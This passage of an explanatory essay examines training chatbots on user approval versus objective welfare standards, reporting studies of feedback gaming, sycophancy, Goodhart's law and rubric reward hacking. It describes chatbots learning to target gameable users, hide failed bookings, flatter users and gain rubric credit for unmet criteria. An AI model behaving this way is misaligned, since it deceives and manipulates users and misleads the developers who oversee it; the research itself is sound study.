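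The chatbot learned to target gameable users even without notes describing them as gullible. In one variant, half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage the people who liked red. In another, nothing distinguished the users at the start, so the chatbot had to infer from the conversation who was gameable. There, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

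### Safety data and model judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples from standard safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. But those tests were poor at detecting the problem, since a chatbot that had learned to target 2 percent of users scored about the same as the original model.

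The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge let much of this subtler behaviour through, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions explained that the user could not and that hiding the error was deception. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the remaining borderline cases to encourage harmful plans.

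The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would do the same. It shows that an ordinary training method can find such users even if there are only a few. It is also weaker evidence about changing people's attitudes than the word "manipulation" suggests. The simulated gambler already wants encouragement, and the traveller gives a good rating because she does not know that the booking failed. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a user's values. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where incentives to influence people should in theory be stronger, but the training was too unstable to test this.

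### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Evidence about real chatbots can bear on three claims: that chatbots tell people what they like to hear, that people's attitudes change as a result, and that training favoured those changes because they raised the reward. A chatbot can flatter people without changing their attitudes, and it can change their attitudes even if nothing in its training rewarded the change. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others, although people often treat it as evidence for all three.

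The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

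Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's other evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Approval signals thus misled the company both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it.

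This is strong evidence that chatbots can become more flattering when developers train them on approval, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the change. OpenAI made several changes at once, including to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, and calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The episode also does not show whether users' attitudes changed. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it would not rule out slower kinds of influence.

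Sycophancy extends beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One dataset contained 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

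It is well established that chatbots often tell people what they like to hear, but the cause is less certain. Williams and colleagues note that earlier research left it unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much the model has already learned from its training text.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable (the flattering version) or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). On a seven-point scale, participants who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing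 to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again.

The difference is large for a single conversation, but Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version to compare against. Some of the difference may have come from the disapproving model making people feel worse about what they had done, rather than the flattering model making them feel better. The researchers found a neutral baseline hard to design because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. They also measured whether participants said they would return, not whether they did.

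*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot for the study. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. The gap between people's willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. People in the flattering group were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70.

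The flattering chatbot did not significantly change how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,099 participants, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with the neutral chatbot did. This is some reason to suspect that the missing baseline matters in the earlier study, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

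The shift in where people look for advice is probably the most important result, because it would directly raise the score of a system evaluated on repeat use. But Ibrahim and colleagues instructed the chatbot to flatter people. Their experiment can therefore show how flattery affects people, but not whether a system trained to increase repeat use would learn to flatter them.

A flattering chatbot can also change beliefs by selecting which evidence users see. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a chatbot that chooses examples based on what the user already believes rather than on how the world is. Suppose someone guesses that a hidden rule allows only even numbers, when it allows any number. If the chatbot offers her 4, 10 and 16, every example is true and fits her guess, so she has no reason to give it up. In the paper's experiment, sycophantic feedback made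 participants less likely to discover the real rule and more confident in their mistaken ones. Random examples that fit the real rule gave participants the counterexamples they needed to correct their guesses.

The largest result in the other direction is from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 economic and social decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet on average it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the two sides' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result,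 82 percent expected the opposite.

The flattery does seem to have affected participants. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank until results were no longer clearly different from those with no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot probably had a moderating effect because it also told people useful things they had not considered, which usually outweighed its bias. Its users made more accurate decisions in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe a study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues, while deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable ones sometimes did.

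Flattery can therefore change how people judge themselves and, over a few weeks, slightly change whom they want to ask for advice. These experiments do not support the claim that ordinary chatbots generally make people's views more extreme. They followed people for three weeks at most, so the results don't show whether any of the changes last.

The studies had different results on how much flattery people want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering chatbot, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like some flattery but not too much, in which case training on approval should eventually stop increasing open flattery. But that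 would not protect people who want much more of it than average, as the gameable users did in simulation.

### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Experiments can isolate causes, but they can't show how often serious problems occur in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a user's conviction that a conspiracy was targeting her. This occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, which would be 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million daily.

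These figures count conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, whether or not they did. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief and built on it. In 0.018 percent, they found signs that the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. They found no clear case of distorted value judgements, but they could only detect one if the user recognised it in the same conversation. They saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not compare a person's attitudes before and after months of use.

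In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because those signs often include regret. A user who has come to believe in a conspiracy may think that Claude has shown her the truth, and rate the conversation accordingly. Developers can learn about this influence from ratings only if the user notices it and objects.

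Conversations with these risks also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that training on approval made Claude more manipulative, since users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The researchers did test whether a reward model would give such behaviour higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it from a chatbot, for example by asking it to make a moral judgement on the user's behalf. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each prompt, which were then scored by a reward model trained to rate helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. Choosing the top-scoring answer from increasingly large samples did not substantially change the rate of problematic answers.

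That result counts against the simple story that users like being misled, the reward model learns this, and training makes the chatbot more misleading. The reward model in this test did not push towards problematic answers, but it would not have corrected a chatbot that already gave them. The test used artificial prompts and a noisy grading method, though, and the reward model was not trained only on what users like. A model fitted to raw thumbs-up ratings might behave differently. Selection for harmful influence is therefore well demonstrated with simulated users, but not yet in a deployed chatbot.

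## What an objective standard has to specify

Developers who distrust users' ratings could instead score a chatbot on how well its users' lives are going. They would then have to define a good life precisely enough for a program to compare any two things the chatbot might do.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this task to drafting a contract. In both cases, someone has to translate goals into terms that will guide another's behaviour, and the translation leaves things out. For a standard of well-being, the developers have to decide at least:

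- which goods count, such as health, knowledge, friendship or achievement
- what each good consists of, such as whether someone Alice has only met online can be a friend
- how much of one good makes up for losing some of another, if any amount does
- whether any good has a threshold that it is especially important to reach
- how the standard applies to different people, such as whether a healthy blood pressure is the same at 25 and at 80
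- who makes these decisions, and who may revise them.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds other questions, including what baseline to compare against and how far ahead to look. Ruan proposes valuing things by what they contribute to people's lasting capacity to flourish, but gives no equation, arguing that formulas should follow these choices and not conceal them. But an optimizer needs a formula, and any formula contains an answer to every question on the list, including those nobody discussed.

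### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum's ten central capabilities are probably the best-known standard that someone has written out. They are living a life of normal length; bodily health; bodily integrity, including safety from assault; using one's senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason, or planning one's own life; affiliation with others; living in relation to animals and nature; play; and political and material control over one's environment.

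Nussbaum answers several of the developers' questions. She holds that a society owes each person a threshold level of every capability, and that plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. Like Sen, she assesses what people are able to do, whether or not they do it, so her standard gives no reason to stop someone who has enough food from choosing to fast.

She leaves each society to decide where the thresholds lie. That suits a constitution, because legislatures and courts can work out the details, but a machine needs a number. Even a number may not determine what the machine should do. Suppose developers set the threshold for health at 100 on some scale, and a clinic's scheduling system can raise either one patient from 95 to 100 or another from 40 to 70. At least two rules fit the aim of getting everyone to 100. Maximizing the number of people who reach the threshold favors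 the first patient, while minimizing the total shortfall favors the second.

The ban on trade-offs causes a similar problem. When two capabilities can't both be secured, Nussbaum regards the choice as tragic and asks how society could avoid facing it again. This is good advice for a government, but the system still has to make the choice in front of it. If its code breaks ties by taking the first capability on the list, the order of the list becomes a weighting. Once everyone is above every threshold, the list doesn't rank the remaining options.

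Capabilities are also harder to observe than behaviour. Alice may never swim because she has no pool nearby or because she dislikes swimming. An assistant scored on how often she swims would push her to swim, while one scored on her opportunities would have to know whether she could swim if she chose to.

### The weights inside the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, or HDI, avoids such gaps by combining everything into one number. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses it to compare countries. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the formula:

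HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

health index = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

income index = (ln income − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

Income here means yearly national income per person, in dollars adjusted for price differences. The logarithm makes each extra dollar count for less as a country gets richer. The education index averages two measures of schooling.

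The formula contains no price for a year of life, but it implies one. Take a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000. One more year of life expectancy raises the health index from 40/65 to 41/65, which multiplies it by 1.025. Because the HDI multiplies its three parts, a rise in income has the same effect if it also multiplies the income index by 1.025. The new income, *y*, must therefore satisfy

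ln(*y*/100) = 1.025 × ln(1,000/100) = 2.360,

so *y* = 100 × e^2.360, or about $1,059. One more year of life is worth $59 of yearly income.

Now take a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $50,000. One more year multiplies the health index by 63/62, so ln(*y*/100) = (63/62) × ln(500) = 6.315, and *y* is about $55,270. The extra year is therefore worth about $5,270. The second country is 50 times richer than the first, but a year of life there is worth about 90 times as much under the index. In the first country, a policy that cost everyone a year of life and raised incomes by $65 would count as progress under the index.

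These prices depend on technical choices that few readers would notice. UNDP sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country had a lower one in the twentieth century. If it had chosen 0, the extra year in the poorer country would be worth $39 instead of $59. The maximum income of $75,000 has no effect on either price, but income above it adds nothing to a country's score. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Brunei and Kazakhstan both score 0.837 and have similar life expectancies. Brunei's income is $75,827 and Kazakhstan's is $30,989, but adults in Kazakhstan have about three more years of schooling.

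The economist Martin Ravallion criticised these trade-offs after UNDP revised the index in 2010. The revision replaced an ordinary average, which let a gain in one component fully make up for a loss in another, with multiplication. Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) found that this change reduced the implied value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. The index now implicitly valued an extra year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. His *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) found the opposite problem with schooling, whose implied value was many times what extra schooling adds to people's earnings.

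Francisco Rodriguez defended the new index for UNDP. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion 2010) reports his argument that such trade-offs were not relevant to the HDI and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion replied that Rodriguez had also praised the new index for limiting how far one component can substitute for another, which is a matter of trade-offs. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano 2017) finds that the alternative Ravallion favoured has more sensible trade-offs, but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

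Rodriguez's defence is reasonable for a league table, whose readers want to compare countries and are not trading years of life for dollars. It would not work for an AI system's target, because an optimizer will make any trade that raises the score.

UNDP's related indices show that a score also depends heavily on how the standard treats different people. Adjusting for inequality lowers Nepal's HDI from 0.622 to 0.437. When UNDP compares women with men, it sets the limits for life expectancy five years higher for women, because women on average have a biological advantage of about that size. Life expectancy in Ecuador is 80.1 years for women and 74.7 for men, yet their health scores are almost equal, at 0.887 and 0.879. A system that maximised equality on this index would have little reason to help men there live as long as women.

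### What happens to the goods left out

The HDI also omits a great deal, including people's relationship with nature. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduces a separate index of that relationship, on which countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same (0.62 and 0.61). A system that maximised the HDI would ignore the relationship except where it affected health, schooling or income.

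*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies such omissions mathematically. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world. More of each is always better for her, but increasing any of them uses up limited resources. She gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of these attributes, where *J* < *L*, and the robot maximizes that objective.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

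Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system's score counts only the first two. With invented starting values, and no attribute able to fall below zero, the results might be:

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
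|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

The first half of the process does a lot of good, and the second half more than undoes it. The score rises throughout.

The main theorem gives conditions under which pursuing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any level, however low. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, this holds if, for example, each additional unit of an attribute adds less value than the last, relative to the resources it uses. Some attribute that the objective omits must also be able to fall far enough.

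That proviso matters because the loss in the table would not be modest if diversity and well-being could fall below zero. The theorem also does not establish how soon the harm begins, so a weak optimizer might stop while it is still doing good. It also assumes that the attributes always compete. In real life, friends may help keep Alice healthy, in which case an assistant scored on her health would have a reason to preserve some of her friendships, though only as far as her health required.

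The proof also doesn't cover a complete list with the wrong weights. If the recommender's score included all four attributes but counted revenue double, it would settle at about 7.6 for revenue and 3.8 for each of the others. The true value would be 18.9, close to the maximum of 20. But this result depends on each attribute becoming harder to raise as it grows. If every unit took the same resources to produce, the recommender would put everything into revenue.

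Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The robot could leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, but someone would have to know what those attributes were. Or the person could keep revising the objective to cover whatever she currently cares about most. This works in the model if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. But the model assumes that her preferences are fixed and that the robot can't influence them, so it leaves out the main problem with relying on her attitudes.

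Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, specifying a safe objective requires an impractically large number of bits of information about what the designer wants. With fewer bits, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will do worse than an untrained system that achieves nothing. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable results instead.

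Both results also apply to objectives that developers learn from people's choices, so developers face the specification problem whether they target preferences or an objective standard. But unlike a list, an overall satisfaction rating can reflect goods the developers never thought of, as long as the person notices losing them.

### Wrong standards and incomplete ones

A standard that lists health and knowledge but forgets friendship is incomplete. A standard that treats being thin as good in itself is wrong. If the assistant could keep everything else in Alice's life as it was, pursuing the incomplete standard would benefit her, because health and knowledge really are good for her. Pursuing the wrong one might not help her even then. Developers can repair an incomplete standard by adding to it, but adding friendship to the wrong one would still leave the assistant trying to make her thin.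 (Even a correct and complete standard can fail if the assistant learns to game the measurements.)

No one can tell from the score which kind of mistake the developers have made, and people with different theories of well-being will classify the same standard differently. An objective list theorist would consider a standard that counts only pleasure incomplete, but a hedonist would say that adding knowledge as a good in its own right makes it wrong.

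### Paternalism

Even a perfect list would face principled objections. One is that it invites *paternalism*, or overriding people's choices for their own good. If only Alice's health counts, her assistant does better by cancelling the pizza she ordered.

The usual reply is that what is good for a person and what others may do to her are separate questions. A friend can believe that Alice eats badly and still think it is none of his business. But an assistant trained only to improve her health has no such reason to hold back unless its developers supply one. They could add self-direction to the list of goods, as Nussbaum includes practical reason, but if self-direction is only one weighted good among others, a large enough gain in health will outweigh it.

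In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) discuss the same difficulty with honesty. They want developers to judge AI systems by results instead of approval, but they recognise that this rewards helpful lies. For example, a patient may be more likely to stick to a treatment after hearing an inflated estimate of its chances. If honesty only added 5 points to a system's score, the system would tell any lie that gained 6. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint, which rules out lying whatever the benefit.

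A similar constraint could forbid the assistant from canceling Alice's orders. Subtler steering would be harder to rule out. Kazeev and Phan would still let a system choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor does, and a capable optimizer could probably influence Alice a great deal through those choices alone.

They also let the user's goal determine which results count. Advice about education, for example, could aim at higher earnings or at greater autonomy. This removes much of the paternalism, but it makes the choice of standard depend on the user's attitudes again. Only the judgement of whether the advice worked remains objective.

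### Alienation

The other objection is that a list can include things a person doesn't care about. Suppose Alice had excellent health, wide knowledge and a successful career, and cared about none of it. Her life would score well on the list, but it seems odd to say it was going well for her. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1986 that something can be good for a person only if she would find it at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and informed. He thought that denying this meant accepting an intolerably alienated conception of her good.

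Defenders of objective lists can point to someone with severe depression. Nothing appeals to her, but food and company still seem good for her. Railton can reply that she would presumably want both if she were well. The theories conflict only over someone who would stay indifferent however much her information or thinking improved, like Heathwood's strange person with no interest in friendship. Intuitions about such a remote case are probably too weak to decide between the theories.

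Another reply is that a person can have some of the most important goods only if she cares about them. Alice isn't friends with someone she feels nothing for, so a careful definition of friendship already includes some of her attitudes. This reply doesn't apply to health or knowledge, which she can have without caring about either. Some philosophers therefore hold that a good benefits a person only if she also endorses it.

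Alice's indifference is also evidence that the developers may have left out what matters most to her, or defined knowledge so narrowly that she has only learned to pass tests. An assistant scored only on the list would have no incentive to check for such mistakes.

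## What happens when an objective measure of welfare becomes a goal

Even if the developers write down the right standard, with health, knowledge and friendship all weighted correctly, they still have to score an assistant on indicators such as Alice's blood pressure, and those are subject to Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Many measures still stay useful for some time after they become targets. How long depends on the ways the measure differs from the goal.

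### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional.* A high score on an imperfect measure is partly luck. If a health service funds whichever exercise programme had the best trial result, the programme will usually do less well afterwards.
- *Extremal.* An extreme score can occur in conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Among the patients doctors usually see, lower blood pressure tends to go with better health, but a patient whose pressure keeps falling will eventually faint.
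- *Causal.* Someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal. Children in homes full of books tend to know more, partly because their parents like reading. Delivering two hundred books to every home would raise the count without changing the parents.
- *Adversarial.* Someone with different aims exploits the measure. If a government publishes surgeons' death rates, a surgeon can improve hers by turning away the riskiest patients.

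Manheim and Garrabrant also call a failure adversarial when the people in charge gave the other party its goal by rewarding results on the measure. Their example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI system in training is in much the same position as the breeders, since it is rewarded for scoring well whether or not it achieves what the measure was meant to track.

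Regressional failure is the mildest of these, and the only one that nobody can avoid. Let *G* be a programme's true benefit, ξ the error in measuring it, and *M* = *G* + ξ the measured benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true benefits average 10 points on some health scale with a variance of 16, and that errors average zero with a variance of 9. Both follow a normal distribution, and they are independent. If a programme measures 20, its expected true benefit is

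10 + 16/(16 + 9) × (20 − 10) = 16.4.

The health service should expect to be disappointed by 3.6 points, but it is still right to choose this programme over an average one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount the scores, as this calculation does. The discount can change the choice. Suppose the score of 20 came from a small trial with an error variance of 36, while another programme scored 15 in a large trial with an error variance of 1. The expected benefits are then 13.1 and 14.7, so the service should fund the programme with the lower score. Extremal failure is harder to correct for in advance, because the developers can learn little from ordinary patients' blood pressure readings about readings that no ordinary patient has.

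### When an imperfect measure stays safe

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find that when someone keeps only the options with higher and higher *M*, the effect on *G* depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that an option with an extreme score probably has a large true benefit too. In the example above, each extra point of score adds 0.64 points of expected benefit, however high the score. If the benefit has a ceiling and the errors have a somewhat thicker tail, the expected benefit eventually stops rising with the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. Under a strong Goodhart's law, which can arise when the error has a thicker tail than the goal, *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top options,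 so selecting for even higher scores does harm.

Even a measure that correlates closely with the goal before it is optimized gives little protection against thick tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, narrowing the choice to less than the top 14 percent of options may be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

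These results mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the benefit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. If the benefit and the error are normally distributed and the benefit varies more than the error, the benefit still rises with the measured score. But the paper also constructs a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the benefit is smallest, as they would if the clinics with the worst care falsified their records the most. The expected benefit then falls towards its minimum as the score rises. In one version, each doubling of the required score cuts the expected benefit to about a quarter.

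Developers can't easily use this theory to certify a measure, because the tail consists of cases they have rarely or never seen. The basic model also describes someone choosing from a fixed set of options, while a capable assistant creates new ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that systems that change their surroundings may thicken the tails. A strong Goodhart's law could appear in their simple simulation of a recommender whose suggestions shift the user's preferences.

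### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001, the British government published annual star ratings for trusts, which are organisations in England's National Health Service. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, and a few key targets counted most. Managers whose trusts did poorly risked public shaming and were more likely to be dismissed. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how this system of "targets and terror" worked up to 2004.

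Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, although more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40 percent. After the target began to count towards their stars, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

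Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt star ratings, so they can be compared with England. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Waiting times outside England had not generally improved.

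Some of the English improvement came from gaming:

- Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In the suspicious records, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and dropped just after it.
- Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.
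- Nine trusts inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records. Not all of this was deliberate, but a later spot check of 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

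The eye clinic took resources from something the score left out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives would lead us to expect. It falsified nothing, so an audit would have found its figures for new patients accurate.

Bevan and Hood report that between 7 and 33 percent of organisations gamed their figures, depending on the study. Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. Patient surveys give a rough idea for emergency departments. Official figures for 2004–05 put the share of patients who got through within four hours at 96 percent. In the survey, only 77 percent said they had, up from 69 percent two years earlier. The official figures therefore probably overstated the departments' performance, but patients noticed an improvement too. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE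 summary of Bevan's research, later had no doubt that the targets had worked and that waits in England fell "sharply and steadily".

A hospital can earn a good score by improving across the board, by neglecting whatever has no target, by meeting the letter of a target while defeating its purpose, or by making up the numbers. The ministry could not use the ratings to tell these hospitals apart, and another study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care.

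Bevan and Hood did not want to abolish targets, since the alternatives had well-known problems. They recommended auditing the data, visiting hospitals, and making it harder to predict what inspectors would check and when. They compared this uncertainty to that of drivers who may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on.

### Training a model against a rubric

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a similar pattern in machine learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they trained language models against a learned reward model and tracked a separate "gold" score that stood for true quality. The gold score rose with training and then declined. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

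Developers now often replace a single overall rating with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria against which a judge, usually another model, scores an answer. This is the closest current training method to an objective list, because the criteria say what a good answer contains whether or not the user likes it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well it holds up on medical and science questions. Their reward for an answer is

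*R* = [Σ *w* × *g* (positive weights) + Σ |*w*| × (1 − *g*) (negative weights)] / Σ |*w*|,

where *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer earns credit for including what the rubric asks for and for avoiding what it penalises.

Take an invented rubric that gives a weight of 5 to naming a drug's main side effect, 3 to telling the patient when to see a doctor, and −2 to stating a false dose. An answer that does all three scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. A shorter one that names the side effect and says nothing false scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The answer with the false dose wins. (The rubrics in the experiment had only positive weights, so they could discourage errors only by rewarding their absence, with criteria such as "contains no medically incorrect statements".)

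Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, twice in each field, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers on the same rubrics but was not used in training. The strong judge's scores matched the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria, while the weak judge's matched on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

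Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. They calculated what share of that credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was therefore for things the panel agreed the answers had not done. The true share may be higher, because one dissenting panel member was enough to exclude a criterion from the count. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share in medicine also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

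Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside medical test. The model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

### A better judge and a worse answer

A strong judge can apply a rubric accurately and still reward bad answers if the rubric is a poor guide to quality. To test for this, the panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original, untrained model. When the panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. When they judged the answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

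| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | **5.63** |
| Factual correctness | **4.85** | 4.00 |
| Relevance | **5.91** | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | **5.71** | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | **4.91** | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics focused much more on what to include than on what to avoid. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, had 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content had only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent in the first group but fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent in the second. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

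A rubric would come out this way because its writer can list the ten facts that a good answer about a drug should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing the answer might say.

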